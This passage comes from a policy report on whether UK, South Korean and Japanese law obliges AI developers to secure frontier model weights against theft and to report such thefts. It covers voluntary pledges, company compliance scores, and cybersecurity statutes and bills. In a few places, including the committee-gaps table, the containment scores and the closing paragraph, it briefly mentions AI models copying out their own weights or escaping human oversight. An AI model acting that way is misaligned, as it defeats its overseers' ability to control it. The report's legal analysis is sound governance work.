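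With these documents, the UK appears to have a longer record of official advice on weights than South Korea or Japan. The government has known since at least 2023 that weights need protection. It has encouraged companies to protect them, including through the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but has chosen not to require it.

### What MPs want to change

In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. None of the ten headings is about the theft of model weights, but closing several of the gaps could make weights more secure.

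| Gap | What closing it could do for weights |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to gain access to models | Let AISI test a model without consent, though inspecting servers would probably need a separate power |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Let an outsider check what a company claims about its security |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Oblige a developer to stop a model from copying its own weights out |
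| No mandatory incident reporting | Oblige a developer to report a theft, if the definition of an incident included one |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Restrict the publication of weights, which is a separate problem from theft |
| Poor liability and redress | Let victims claim compensation from a developer that guarded its weights carelessly |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Make it safer for staff to report bad security |

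The third gap is the most promising basis for a duty to protect model weights, because it concerns models that a company has trained but not released. South Korea's Article 32 and Japan's proposed amendments may not cover these models. However, rules on containment would probably focus on what an AI does, so a company could keep a model from escaping but fail to stop an employee from taking a copy.

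The committee also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. As with the Korean duty to mitigate risk, it would be unclear whether a developer could comply with a general duty to prevent harm without securing its weights. If MPs want the duty to cover weight theft, it would be better to mention theft explicitly.

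### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Ministers defend the voluntary approach mainly as a way to keep access to American models. Reynolds made this argument, and Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to US tools if a new regulator is created. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays their arrival. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

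These figures support the argument only weakly. The EU has an AI Act and the UK does not, yet they differ by only four percentage points, and other differences between the two markets, such as their competition rules, may explain part of that gap. Companies also delayed some releases in Britain, even though it had no frontier AI statute to deter them.

The fear of losing access is more plausible for compulsory testing than for weight security. A company that must wait for a government test may launch late or launch elsewhere first. A duty to guard weights need not delay a launch, and developers already have commercial reasons to guard them. Most of the largest American developers have signed the EU's code, which includes detailed measures on weights, and still do business in Europe. A British duty that accepted compliance with the EU's code would add little to their costs.

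Reynolds also said that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. The committee accepts part of this point, since firms based in the United States and China develop most frontier models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. But Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American. Parliament can regulate what companies do in Britain, including how they vet and monitor staff with access to the weights. For models developed abroad, it could attach conditions to sales, as the EU does. Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin.

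Speed is a better reason to prefer voluntary agreements. The government created AISI in 2023 and put it to work testing models, but the bill that Labour promised in 2024 never appeared. Officials can revise an agreement when a new kind of attack emerges, whereas Parliament may need years to amend an act. As in Japan, this is a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but not to do without a short, general duty.

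Expertise is a further advantage. EconoTimes reports that the latest Budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Narayan argues that the government must understand the risks for itself rather than rely solely on the companies to assess them. A regulator needs expertise too. Britain has the specialists, but it has withheld the power to fine companies that the EU gave its AI Office, which may be understaffed. The American case studies by Mitch and colleagues suggest that a working security regime needs both expertise and enforcement power.

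The committee's main objection is that companies may not remain willing to cooperate. A company can withdraw when its relations with ministers worsen, when a competitor is about to launch or when its own government asks it to. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, has called for testing before release to become the norm. A norm would put more pressure on companies than separate agreements do, but a company could still refuse.

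Relying on goodwill also makes poor weight security harder to find, because the developers with the worst security have the least reason to invite an inspection that would expose it. AISI is therefore likely to learn most about companies with better security, which need its help less. If a company with poor security lost control of its weights, no agreement would give the government a legal remedy.

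In advice that the Cabinet Office published, Narayan told companies in October that they should "not release the system" if they cannot adequately control its risks. A developer that followed this advice would still have the weights on its servers. A hostile state would particularly like to steal a model that is too dangerous to release, and AISI has no power to make the developer protect it.

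## Voluntary security promises that all three governments have backed

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have all endorsed international advice that AI developers should protect model weights. The main texts are the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct and a set of guidelines from national security agencies. All of them are voluntary, and none commits a government to making developers secure their weights. Independent assessments have found that many companies disclose little or nothing about how they protect their weights.

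### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The UK and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit in May 2024 and announced on its first day that 16 companies had agreed to a list of safety commitments. Two of the companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean, and none is Japanese. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as one signatory, so DeepMind, which is based in London, takes part through its American parent. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

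The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mentions model weights twice. The companies promise to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, so as to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework should explain how they will keep severe risks within limits they have set, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

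Neither promise sets a minimum level of security. A company can invest in security and still have weights that are easy to steal, and each company decides for itself whether its controls are "robust". The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

The text describes the promises as "voluntary commitments", and only the companies make them. The British and Korean governments announced them but did not promise to enforce them or legislate on the subject. Japan was less involved. Its leader joined those of nine other countries and the European Union in a separate statement on international cooperation, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

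Under one clause, companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered), as appropriate. South Korea's government could therefore ask Naver and Samsung in confidence how they guard their weights. No Japanese company was among the original signatories. Google's home government is that of the United States, but Britain's AISI could still count as a trusted actor if the company decided that it did.

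### The Hiroshima Process code of 2023

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it held the presidency of the G7, a group of large democratic economies that includes the UK but not South Korea. That October, G7 leaders agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The sixth of its eleven actions is to "invest in and implement robust security controls".

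The explanation of this action starts weakly, with controls that "may include securing model weights". It then becomes more demanding. Developers should:

- store and work with weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access";
- review their security measures regularly and keep them to a high standard;
- run a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets, for example by limiting access to unreleased weights.

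These recommendations go further than the Seoul commitments because they describe the conditions in which a company should keep its weights, not only what it should spend money on or write about. If a statute repeated the second half of the sixth action with "must" in place of "should", it would impose a protection duty. The fourth action nearly covers theft reporting. Under it, developers should "work towards" reporting incidents and should share information on security risks with the relevant public authorities, but it sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

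The G7 offered all this as "voluntary guidance" that organisations "may endorse", and let each country implement it in its own way. It said developers should follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The EU has since adopted such an approach for weights. Japan and the UK had not done so by early December 2026, three years after they agreed the code.

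Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, welcomed the package that contains the code as a promising signal of international alignment. The G7 governments agreed on what to advise companies, but not that the law should require companies to follow that advice.

The governments themselves made one promise in the code, to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations follow it. They did this through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which now publishes reports that companies write about themselves. The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy research group CAIDP. Seven Japanese companies took part: NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also took part, but Naver and Samsung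 did not.

The reports let readers compare companies' public statements, and they give Japanese developers a reason to write down their security practices. But companies answer the questions themselves, and nobody inspects their servers to check the answers. Participants also include a preparatory school, so taking part doesn't show that an organisation has frontier weights to protect.

### The security agencies' guidelines of 2023

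Agencies from all three countries backed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, led the work. South Korea took part through its National Intelligence Service, and Japan through its national cybersecurity centre and a science and technology secretariat in the Cabinet Office. Agencies from 18 countries backed the document, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

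The guidelines include advice on theft that the British government later built into its own code. They also recommend access controls on models and training systems "in research and development as well as deployment". This advice covers a finished model in the weeks before its release, a period that South Korea's Article 32 and Japan's proposed amendments may not cover. The guidelines further recommend that developers compute a cryptographic hash of the weights file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can reveal tampering, but it does not stop a thief from copying the file.

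The document is advisory, and the agencies disclaim liability for any loss from its use. They wrote it mainly for organisations that build products on models that they or others host, and they acknowledge that not every recommendation will suit every reader. It contains no separate standard for frontier developers targeted by foreign intelligence services.

The guidelines are the best evidence that the three governments see the threat the same way, because officials from each endorsed the warning about stolen weights. Ignorance of the threat is therefore unlikely to explain why none of them legally requires developers to secure model weights.

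| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | Secure development guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | October 2023 | November 2023 |
| Who makes the promise or gives the advice? | 16 companies at first, later more | G7 governments | Government bodies from 18 countries |
| South Korea | Government co-hosted; Naver and Samsung signed | Not a G7 member | National Intelligence Service |
| Japan | No company among the first 16 | Led the process as G7 president | Cybersecurity centre and Cabinet Office secretariat |
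| United Kingdom | Government co-hosted; Google DeepMind takes part through Google | G7 member | NCSC |
| What should developers do about weights? | Invest in safeguards and explain their controls | Keep weights in a secure environment with limited access | Control access and protect models from theft |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Advisory |

### Have companies kept their promises?

The most direct evidence concerns an older American pledge, in which 16 companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards. The Seoul text repeats this promise almost exactly, and nine of the companies were also among the original Seoul signatories. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had done what they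 promised.

The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three concern weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

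The average score for weight security was 17%, compared with 53% across all the commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including four of the nine that also signed in Seoul (Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider risk programme.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Some of the 16 hardly develop models, so they may have few weights to guard. But at least one company met each indicator, which suggests, as Wang and colleagues argue, that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

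Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies with a published framework. Ten of them, including Naver, are among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Samsung, which had also promised to publish a framework by early 2025, is not among the twelve.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers what they call containment, meaning security controls to prevent people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. The scores varied more for these controls than for any other way of reducing risk:

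| Company | Score for containment measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| Naver | 0% |
| xAI | 0% |

Amazon did well because it devoted nearly three pages to its security, including the encryption standards it uses. The framework from Naver, a Korean company, describes no containment measures, so an outsider can't learn from it how Naver would protect a dangerous model from theft. Naver is more specific about testing, and promises to evaluate its models for dangerous abilities every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

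Google DeepMind's framework is better at specifying how much security a model needs as it becomes more capable. It links capability levels to RAND's security levels and gives reasons for each link, which earned it 75% on one criterion and 50% on another. However, for one of these levels it describes stronger security as "recommended", which is a weak word for a company to use about its own conduct.

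Hardly any company had outsiders confirm that its security was good enough. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for doing this, and each scored 25% for it. In August 2024, METR noted that every policy it had studied committed the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. By the end of 2025 more companies had policies, but at least two of them had published no details of this commitment.

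These scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company with excellent security and a vague framework would score badly, while one that described controls it had never installed might score well. The benchmark is also demanding. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score only 54% overall, and the median was 18%. The zeros are more informative than the averages because the companies had promised in Seoul to explain their controls for weights, and a framework that describes no such controls does not keep that promise.

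Neither study scored a Japanese company. For Japan's developers, the main public evidence is what they report about themselves through the OECD.

More recent evidence is less specific. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave companies grades from B- to F for their safety frameworks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Weight security is not one of the six areas, so a company's grade is weak evidence of how well it guards its weights.

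The index does show how easily companies can withdraw a voluntary promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. All four had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within their thresholds. The finding does not cover promises to secure weights, which may last longer because security costs a company less than a pause. But nothing in the Seoul text would stop a company from weakening those promises too.

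### What happened at the New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit in the series in February 2026, after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It produced a new set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian developers took part. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes two pledges, one to track how people adopt AI and one to improve its performance across languages and cultures. Neither concerns the security of weights.

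The governments' declaration mentioned security only in general terms. It called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust, and 86 countries and two international organisations signed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It contained no concrete commitments, so it could not strengthen the promises the companies had made in Seoul about weights.

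The New Delhi texts did not cancel the Seoul commitments, which companies can still follow. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the summit's purpose as a shift from AI safety towards the spread of AI and economic development. Countries with few frontier developers have good reason to care more about access to AI than about how an American company stores its model weights. But the shift means that the most specific promise on weights from this series of summits dates from 2024, when models were far less capable.

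### What the promises can do without being law

Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, said in the UK government's announcement that the promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

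Stelling and colleagues point out that EU and Californian rules now rely on the kind of framework that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul. California's clause on unreleased weights is also worded much like the one from Seoul. The state now requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

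The texts have so far led only to more guidance in the three countries. Japan's business guidelines draw on the Hiroshima code, and Britain's cyber security code for AI builds on the agencies' guidelines. Lee Jong Ho, the Korean minister at the Seoul summit, said he was confident the commitments would become "a best practice in the global AI industry ecosystem". However, Article 32 and the Draft Notice's definitions do not repeat the commitments' wording on weights.

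Contracts can make both this advice and the European standard based on Britain's code binding without legislation. The agencies' guidelines advise anyone who uses an outside company's model to examine that company's security first, and to hold suppliers to the standards they apply to other software. Governments that fund the development of national models could also make weight security a condition of the money. Such contracts are often confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether buyers ask about weights. A contract also protects only its parties, who usually would not include the people a thief later harms.

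The promises could also matter in court. Suppose someone stole a model from a developer in London and used it to attack a hospital, which then sued the developer for negligence. The court would have to decide what a reasonably careful developer does to protect its weights. The hospital could cite the Seoul commitments if the developer had signed them, and the guidelines as evidence that the danger was well known and that specialists had recommended precautions. The developer could reply that the documents are expressly voluntary and set no measurable standard. It might also cite the low scores that Wang and Stelling found, to argue that its security was no worse than its competitors'. The court need not accept poor security as reasonable just because it is common. The hospital would also have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that better security would have prevented the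 attack.

No court in the three countries appears to have decided such a case, and judges have had few chances to, because no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Investors or customers might have an easier claim if a company had lied to them about its security, because they would need to prove only that the statement was false and that relying on it harmed them. The risk of such claims gives companies a reason to describe their security accurately or to say as little about it as they can.

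## What other security laws would require after a theft of weights

Courts cannot enforce the promises that companies made in Seoul. Under South Korea's general laws, a developer whose weights were stolen by hackers would probably have to report the theft within 24 hours. This gives the South Korean government some basis for arguing that its laws on hacking, technology leaks and espionage make a special rule for model weights unnecessary. In Japan and the United Kingdom, as the law stood in early December 2026, the same developer would probably not have to tell anyone.

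Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and sells online access to it only in its own country. It does no business in the EU or the United States, and it keeps the weights private on its own servers. A foreign intruder breaks into those servers over the internet and copies the weights. The developer discovers this a week later, when the online service is still running normally and nobody has yet been harmed.

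The EU's AI Act does not apply, because the developer has not put the model on the EU market. South Korea's Article 32 apparently does not require the developer to report a theft that has harmed nobody, and Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require it to report any theft. Any duty to report would therefore come from general laws.

Data protection law would matter if the intruder had also copied customer records, since all three countries require companies to report serious leaks of personal data. Models can memorise personal data from their training text, so a regulator might argue that the weights contain it too. But this protection would be incidental, because it would depend on whose details the model had memorised rather than on what a thief could do with the model.

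### Laws that punish the thief

South Korea's Network Act, Japan's Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 all make it a crime to break into a computer system. The British government plans to update its act and to create a "Cyber Crime Risk Order", according to DLA Piper.

Section 2 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The weights of a private frontier model would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret, because they are valuable, they are not generally known, and their owner would be expected to protect them. The definition applies even if the owner has not protected them. A developer that left its weights on an unprotected server would still be a victim under the act, and would not have committed an offence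 under it by being careless.

These laws may deter some thieves, especially employees and others whom the police can arrest. They are less likely to deter a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. They do not require the developer to protect the weights or report the theft. Ordinary trade secret law does, however, give developers an incentive to guard their weights, because an owner that takes no care to keep information secret can lose the right to sue over it.

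### Seoul: the Network Act

The Network Act is South Korea's general law on the security of online services. It covers companies that provide information over telecommunications networks for profit. The act applies to the developer because it sells access to its model online. A laboratory that had trained a model but not yet launched a service might fall outside the act.

#### Before the theft

Article 45 requires service providers to take measures to protect the networks they use for their services and the reliability of the information on them. The Ministry of Science and ICT publishes a list of suitable measures, including some against unauthorised access and leaks. The ministry can recommend that companies follow the list, but Article 45 does not let it fine a company merely for ignoring the recommendation.

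Article 45 arguably imposes a duty to protect weights, though a weak one. The developer needs a copy of the weights on its network to answer customers' prompts, and if it left that copy open to anyone, it could hardly claim to have taken measures against leaks. However, the article is about networks that companies use to provide services, so it might not cover another copy kept on a separate research cluster.

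Larger companies face a stricter requirement. A company that earns at least 10 billion won a year from online services, or has at least one million users a day, must have its information security management certified. Auditors check about 80 controls, including access control and encryption. The Korean law firm Hwawoo expects audits from 2026 to test real systems instead of relying mainly on documents, according to its briefing *2026년 기업보안의 핵심 키워드는 '자율형 AI 대응'과 '이사회 책임 강화'*. Such tests would make auditors more likely to notice an unprotected weights file.

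Certification does not show that a company could stop a foreign intelligence service, though. SK Telecom held a certificate when hackers took data on more than 20 million of its customers in 2025. The controls suit ordinary online businesses, and the scheme does not require stronger security for a file that could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid.

#### After the theft

The Network Act is much more useful once the developer discovers the theft. Article 48-3 requires service providers to report an "intrusion incident" to the ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The act defines an intrusion incident by the kind of attack, such as hacking or bypassing a login, rather than by the resulting harm, so the developer must report the break-in even if its service is still running and nobody has been hurt.

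This reporting duty covers the theft of weights, although the drafters probably did not have weights in mind, so it could also alert the ministry to a theft that Article 32 does not require the developer to report. The ministry can then investigate the cause and order the developer to take steps to prevent another incident. Such an order could be more useful than the report because it lets the ministry demand specific security improvements.

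The duty depends on how the weights were stolen. If an employee with permission to use them carried them out on a drive, the developer could argue that nobody had attacked its network. This exception is serious because RAND's list of attacks includes bribery. The act also treats the theft of a frontier model like the theft of any other data, and does not require officials to assess what the thief could do with the model.

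Before the 2026 reforms, a company that failed to report faced a fine of up to 30 million won, the same small maximum as under the AI Basic Act. A developer that could afford to train this model might well choose to pay the fine rather than tell customers and investors that its most valuable asset had been stolen.

#### The 2026 reforms

The government has been trying to raise the penalties for such concealment. Hwawoo describes plans for penalties of up to 3% of sales for companies that hide an incident or deliberately delay reporting it. For a developer with annual sales of 100 billion won, the maximum would be 3 billion won, a hundred times the earlier maximum fine. The plans also include penalties of 10% of sales for grave information leaks, and damages of up to five times the loss. Large leaks of personal data prompted these proposals, so it is unclear whether a theft of weights alone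 would lead to the 10% penalty.

An amendment to the Network Act became law on 31 March 2026, after a series of breaches at mobile phone and financial companies. An April 2026 briefing by Shin & Kim explains one of its main additions, Article 45-5, which takes effect on 1 April 2027. Every year, the ministry will assess the security of companies above a certain size. It can demand documents, publish the results and recommend improvements. A company that receives a recommendation must make a sincere effort to follow it and report what it has done.

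The new article could help protect weights if assessors ask about them. But the fine of up to 30 million won applies to companies that refuse to hand over documents or submit false ones, not to companies with poor security. The government still has to decide how large a company must be before the ministry assesses it. A young AI developer with an expensive model and few customers might be too small to be assessed, because the article measures size by things like revenue and user numbers.

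The ministry announced a further plan in May 2026, in response to AI models that are good at hacking. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026), major companies that could suffer significant damage from AI attacks will have to keep track of their equipment, look for weaknesses and install security updates, and ministries will check that they do. A frontier developer could be one of these companies. The government will also convene an investigation committee immediately when an incident involves an AI service, which could bring in specialists quickly after a theft of weights if the government hears about it.

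### Seoul: designated technologies

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act comes closest to the kind of law needed to secure model weights. It lets the industry minister designate as a "national core technology" any technology whose leak abroad could seriously damage national security or the economy. The holder must then protect it, for example by setting up restricted areas, controlling entry and managing the staff who handle it. If a leak happens or seems likely, the holder must immediately tell the minister and an intelligence or investigative agency.

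These duties would fit the theft of a model well. The holder must act before a theft and must report a leak even if nobody has been hurt, whether an employee or a hacker was responsible. The penalties for a holder that neglects its duties are small, but the act imposes very severe ones on people who take designated technology abroad.

The developer in Seoul has no duty under the act to protect its weights as a core technology unless they are designated as one. The list of core technologies consists of specific items in fields such as chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding, and the weights of general-purpose AI models do not appear to be on it. The reporting duty also covers some industrial technology from state-funded research projects, so a developer with government support might have to report a theft, but the developer in this case trained its model with its own money.

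### Tokyo: economic security without weights

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 sounds as though it should cover the theft of a strategically important AI model. It has four parts, and none of them obliges this developer to protect its weights:

- The first part supports supplies of critical goods, including chips and cloud software. Companies can apply for help, but those that do not apply take on no duties.
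- The second requires operators of essential infrastructure to notify the government before they install important equipment, so that it can look for risks of sabotage. The 15 sectors include electricity, finance and telecommunications, but not AI development.
- The third funds research on important technologies, including AI. Participants may have to keep information they receive from the government secret.
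- The fourth lets the government keep certain patent applications secret, and requires the applicants to prevent leaks of the inventions.

Japan's patent rules make a private company guard its own technology for the sake of national security, so Japanese law is not opposed to such a duty in principle. But the duty starts with a patent application, and a developer has no reason to put a file of weights in one. Even if the government kept an application for a new training method secret, the duty would cover the method and not the weights it produced.

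A later law, in force since May 2025, protects economic security information that the government has designated. Companies that receive such information must handle it securely, and their staff need clearance. This law does not apply to the developer's weights either, because the developer made them itself rather than receiving them from the government.

#### Export control

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to provide certain technologies to people abroad. It covers technologies on a government list, and others if they might contribute to weapons. Frontier model weights do not appear to be on the list. Even if they were, the Act would require a developer to obtain a licence before providing them, and a developer whose weights are stolen without its knowledge has not provided them.

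The act is concerned with transactions and deliberate transfers, so it would stretch the law a long way to argue that leaving a controlled file on a badly protected server amounts to making it available abroad. Businesses that export controlled technology must also have internal procedures for checking what needs a licence. A company could follow these procedures carefully and still have a server that is easy to break into, so export control does not contain a duty to secure weights.

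A government could add weights to an export control list fairly quickly. The United States published a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A similar Japanese rule would restrict a developer that wanted to send its weights to a foreign data centre, and officials could make good security there a condition of the licence. The rule would not protect weights that the developer intended to keep in Japan.

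#### The active cyber defence laws

In May 2025 Japan's Diet passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They let the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack, and let the police and the Self-Defense Forces disable computers that attackers are using. They also require infrastructure operators to register important computers and report intrusions into them. The reporting duties were due to start by November 2026. An operator that disobeys an order to comply faces a fine of up to 2 million yen.

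The duty to report applies only to operators that the government has designated under the 2022 act, so the developer does not have to report the theft. The result might be different for a telecommunications company that also develops AI. Companies in the NTT and SoftBank groups are designated operators, and both groups build AI models. However, the duty concerns the computers that keep the essential service running. An intrusion into the company's AI research cluster would not obviously count unless the attacker had used the cluster to reach the telephone network.

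The new powers could still benefit the developer if it chose to ask for help. The government might recognise the attackers' methods, warn other companies or disable a server still in use against Japanese targets. But these powers exist to prevent serious damage from attacks, not to recover files. The thief could have made more copies by the time the developer noticed, and disabling one server would not remove copies stored elsewhere.

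The developer in Tokyo could report the theft to the police or the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and a responsible company probably would, but keeping the theft secret would not break any of these laws. The amendments to the AI Promotion Act that the government outlined in November would probably not change this.

### London: the NIS Regulations

Britain's main cybersecurity rules for private companies are the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. They cover operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A company they cover must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure its systems, and can be fined up to £17 million.

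AI development is not on this list, so a developer is most likely to be covered if it counts as a cloud provider. The regulations define cloud computing as access to a scalable and elastic pool of shared computing resources. Customers who send prompts to a model use the developer's computers, and the developer adds machines when demand rises, but customers are paying for the model's answers and cannot use the machines for anything else. The law firm Travers Smith notes in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the scope of the current definition has caused some uncertainty.

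If the developer is a cloud provider, the regulations require it to protect the weights. They define security to include the confidentiality of stored data, and the weights are stored on the systems that provide the service. The regulator, the Information Commissioner, could act if the developer's security had been poor.

The reporting duty is less useful. A cloud provider has to report an incident within 72 hours if the incident has a substantial impact on the service. The intruder copied a file and left the service running, so the developer would probably not have to report the theft, however valuable or dangerous the model was.

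### London: the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend these regulations. Hogan Lovells call it the first major overhaul of British cybersecurity legislation in almost a decade. It was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Even after the bill passes, most of its duties will need further regulations to bring them into force. Those duties are not expected to take effect until around 2028, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff.

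The bill would remove the main weakness in the reporting rules by requiring companies to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems, even if the service is not disrupted. A theft of weights could meet this test. Companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours to both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. Digital service providers would then have to inform customers likely to have been adversely affected, although a theft of weights alone might not affect any customer.

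The developer would still have to fall within the bill's scope. In August, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that she wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots, so the bill's text evidently did not make this clear to her.

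The bill also brings companies that manage other organisations' IT systems into scope. Most chatbot providers would not count, but a developer whose AI agents run a customer's network might. This would be an odd way to decide which weights deserve protection, since two models with the same abilities could be treated differently depending on what their developers sell.

#### Data centres

The bill treats data centres above certain sizes as essential services. A minister told the Lords that this would ensure data centres "take steps to secure their networks", according to Westminster Brief. In the bill as introduced, the size threshold is 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner.

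The developer would easily exceed 10 megawatts if it trained the model in its own building. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The developer therefore needs around 58,000 chips for a total of 2 × 10^26. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, they need about 81 megawatts. A smaller data centre could do the same training more slowly, but one below 10 megawatts would take more than two years.

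It is less clear that the duty would cover the weights. The essential service is the data centre, which provides space, power, cooling and connections for computers. The operator must secure the systems this service depends on. An intruder who logs in to the developer's storage with a stolen password does not interfere with the power or cooling. If the developer owns the data centre, a regulator could argue that the storage is part of the regulated systems, but the developer could reasonably disagree.

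A developer that rents data centre space would be in an even weaker position, because the legal duty would fall on the data centre company. That company may have no access to its customers' files and no way to know that somebody has copied one. Locks and guards would make physical theft harder, but they would not have stopped the intruder in this case, who came in over the internet.

#### Critical suppliers and the AI amendment

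Regulators could also bring the developer into scope by designating it as a critical supplier. According to DLA Piper, this power covers suppliers whose disruption could have a significant impact on an essential or digital service. The government's examples, as cited by Travers Smith, are companies that supply diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on the developer's model, a regulator could designate the developer, which would then have security and reporting duties.

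The test depends on what would happen if the supply stopped, so a developer whose model no essential service uses would not qualify, however dangerous the model could be if stolen. The developer of a much weaker model might qualify because a water company could not do without it.

The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Smith reads it more broadly, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. In her example, a developer comes into scope because an energy company or data centre uses its model.

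Smith opposes the clause, and broad powers often become narrower once ministers write the regulations. But even the powers she describes are powers to inspect and test, which do not by themselves require anyone to secure weights. They could lead to such a requirement if an inspection found bad security and the regulations let ministers order the company to fix it.

The government's interest in near misses is the most promising sign that companies might have to report a theft of weights. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers were considering how companies could identify and report near misses under the bill. A stolen model that nobody has yet misused resembles a near miss because it poses a real danger but has not yet caused harm. However, the Cabinet Office said the aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and gave the example of AI systems that escape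 human oversight. Regulations that follow this description closely could cover a model that copies out its own weights but not a foreign spy who steals them.
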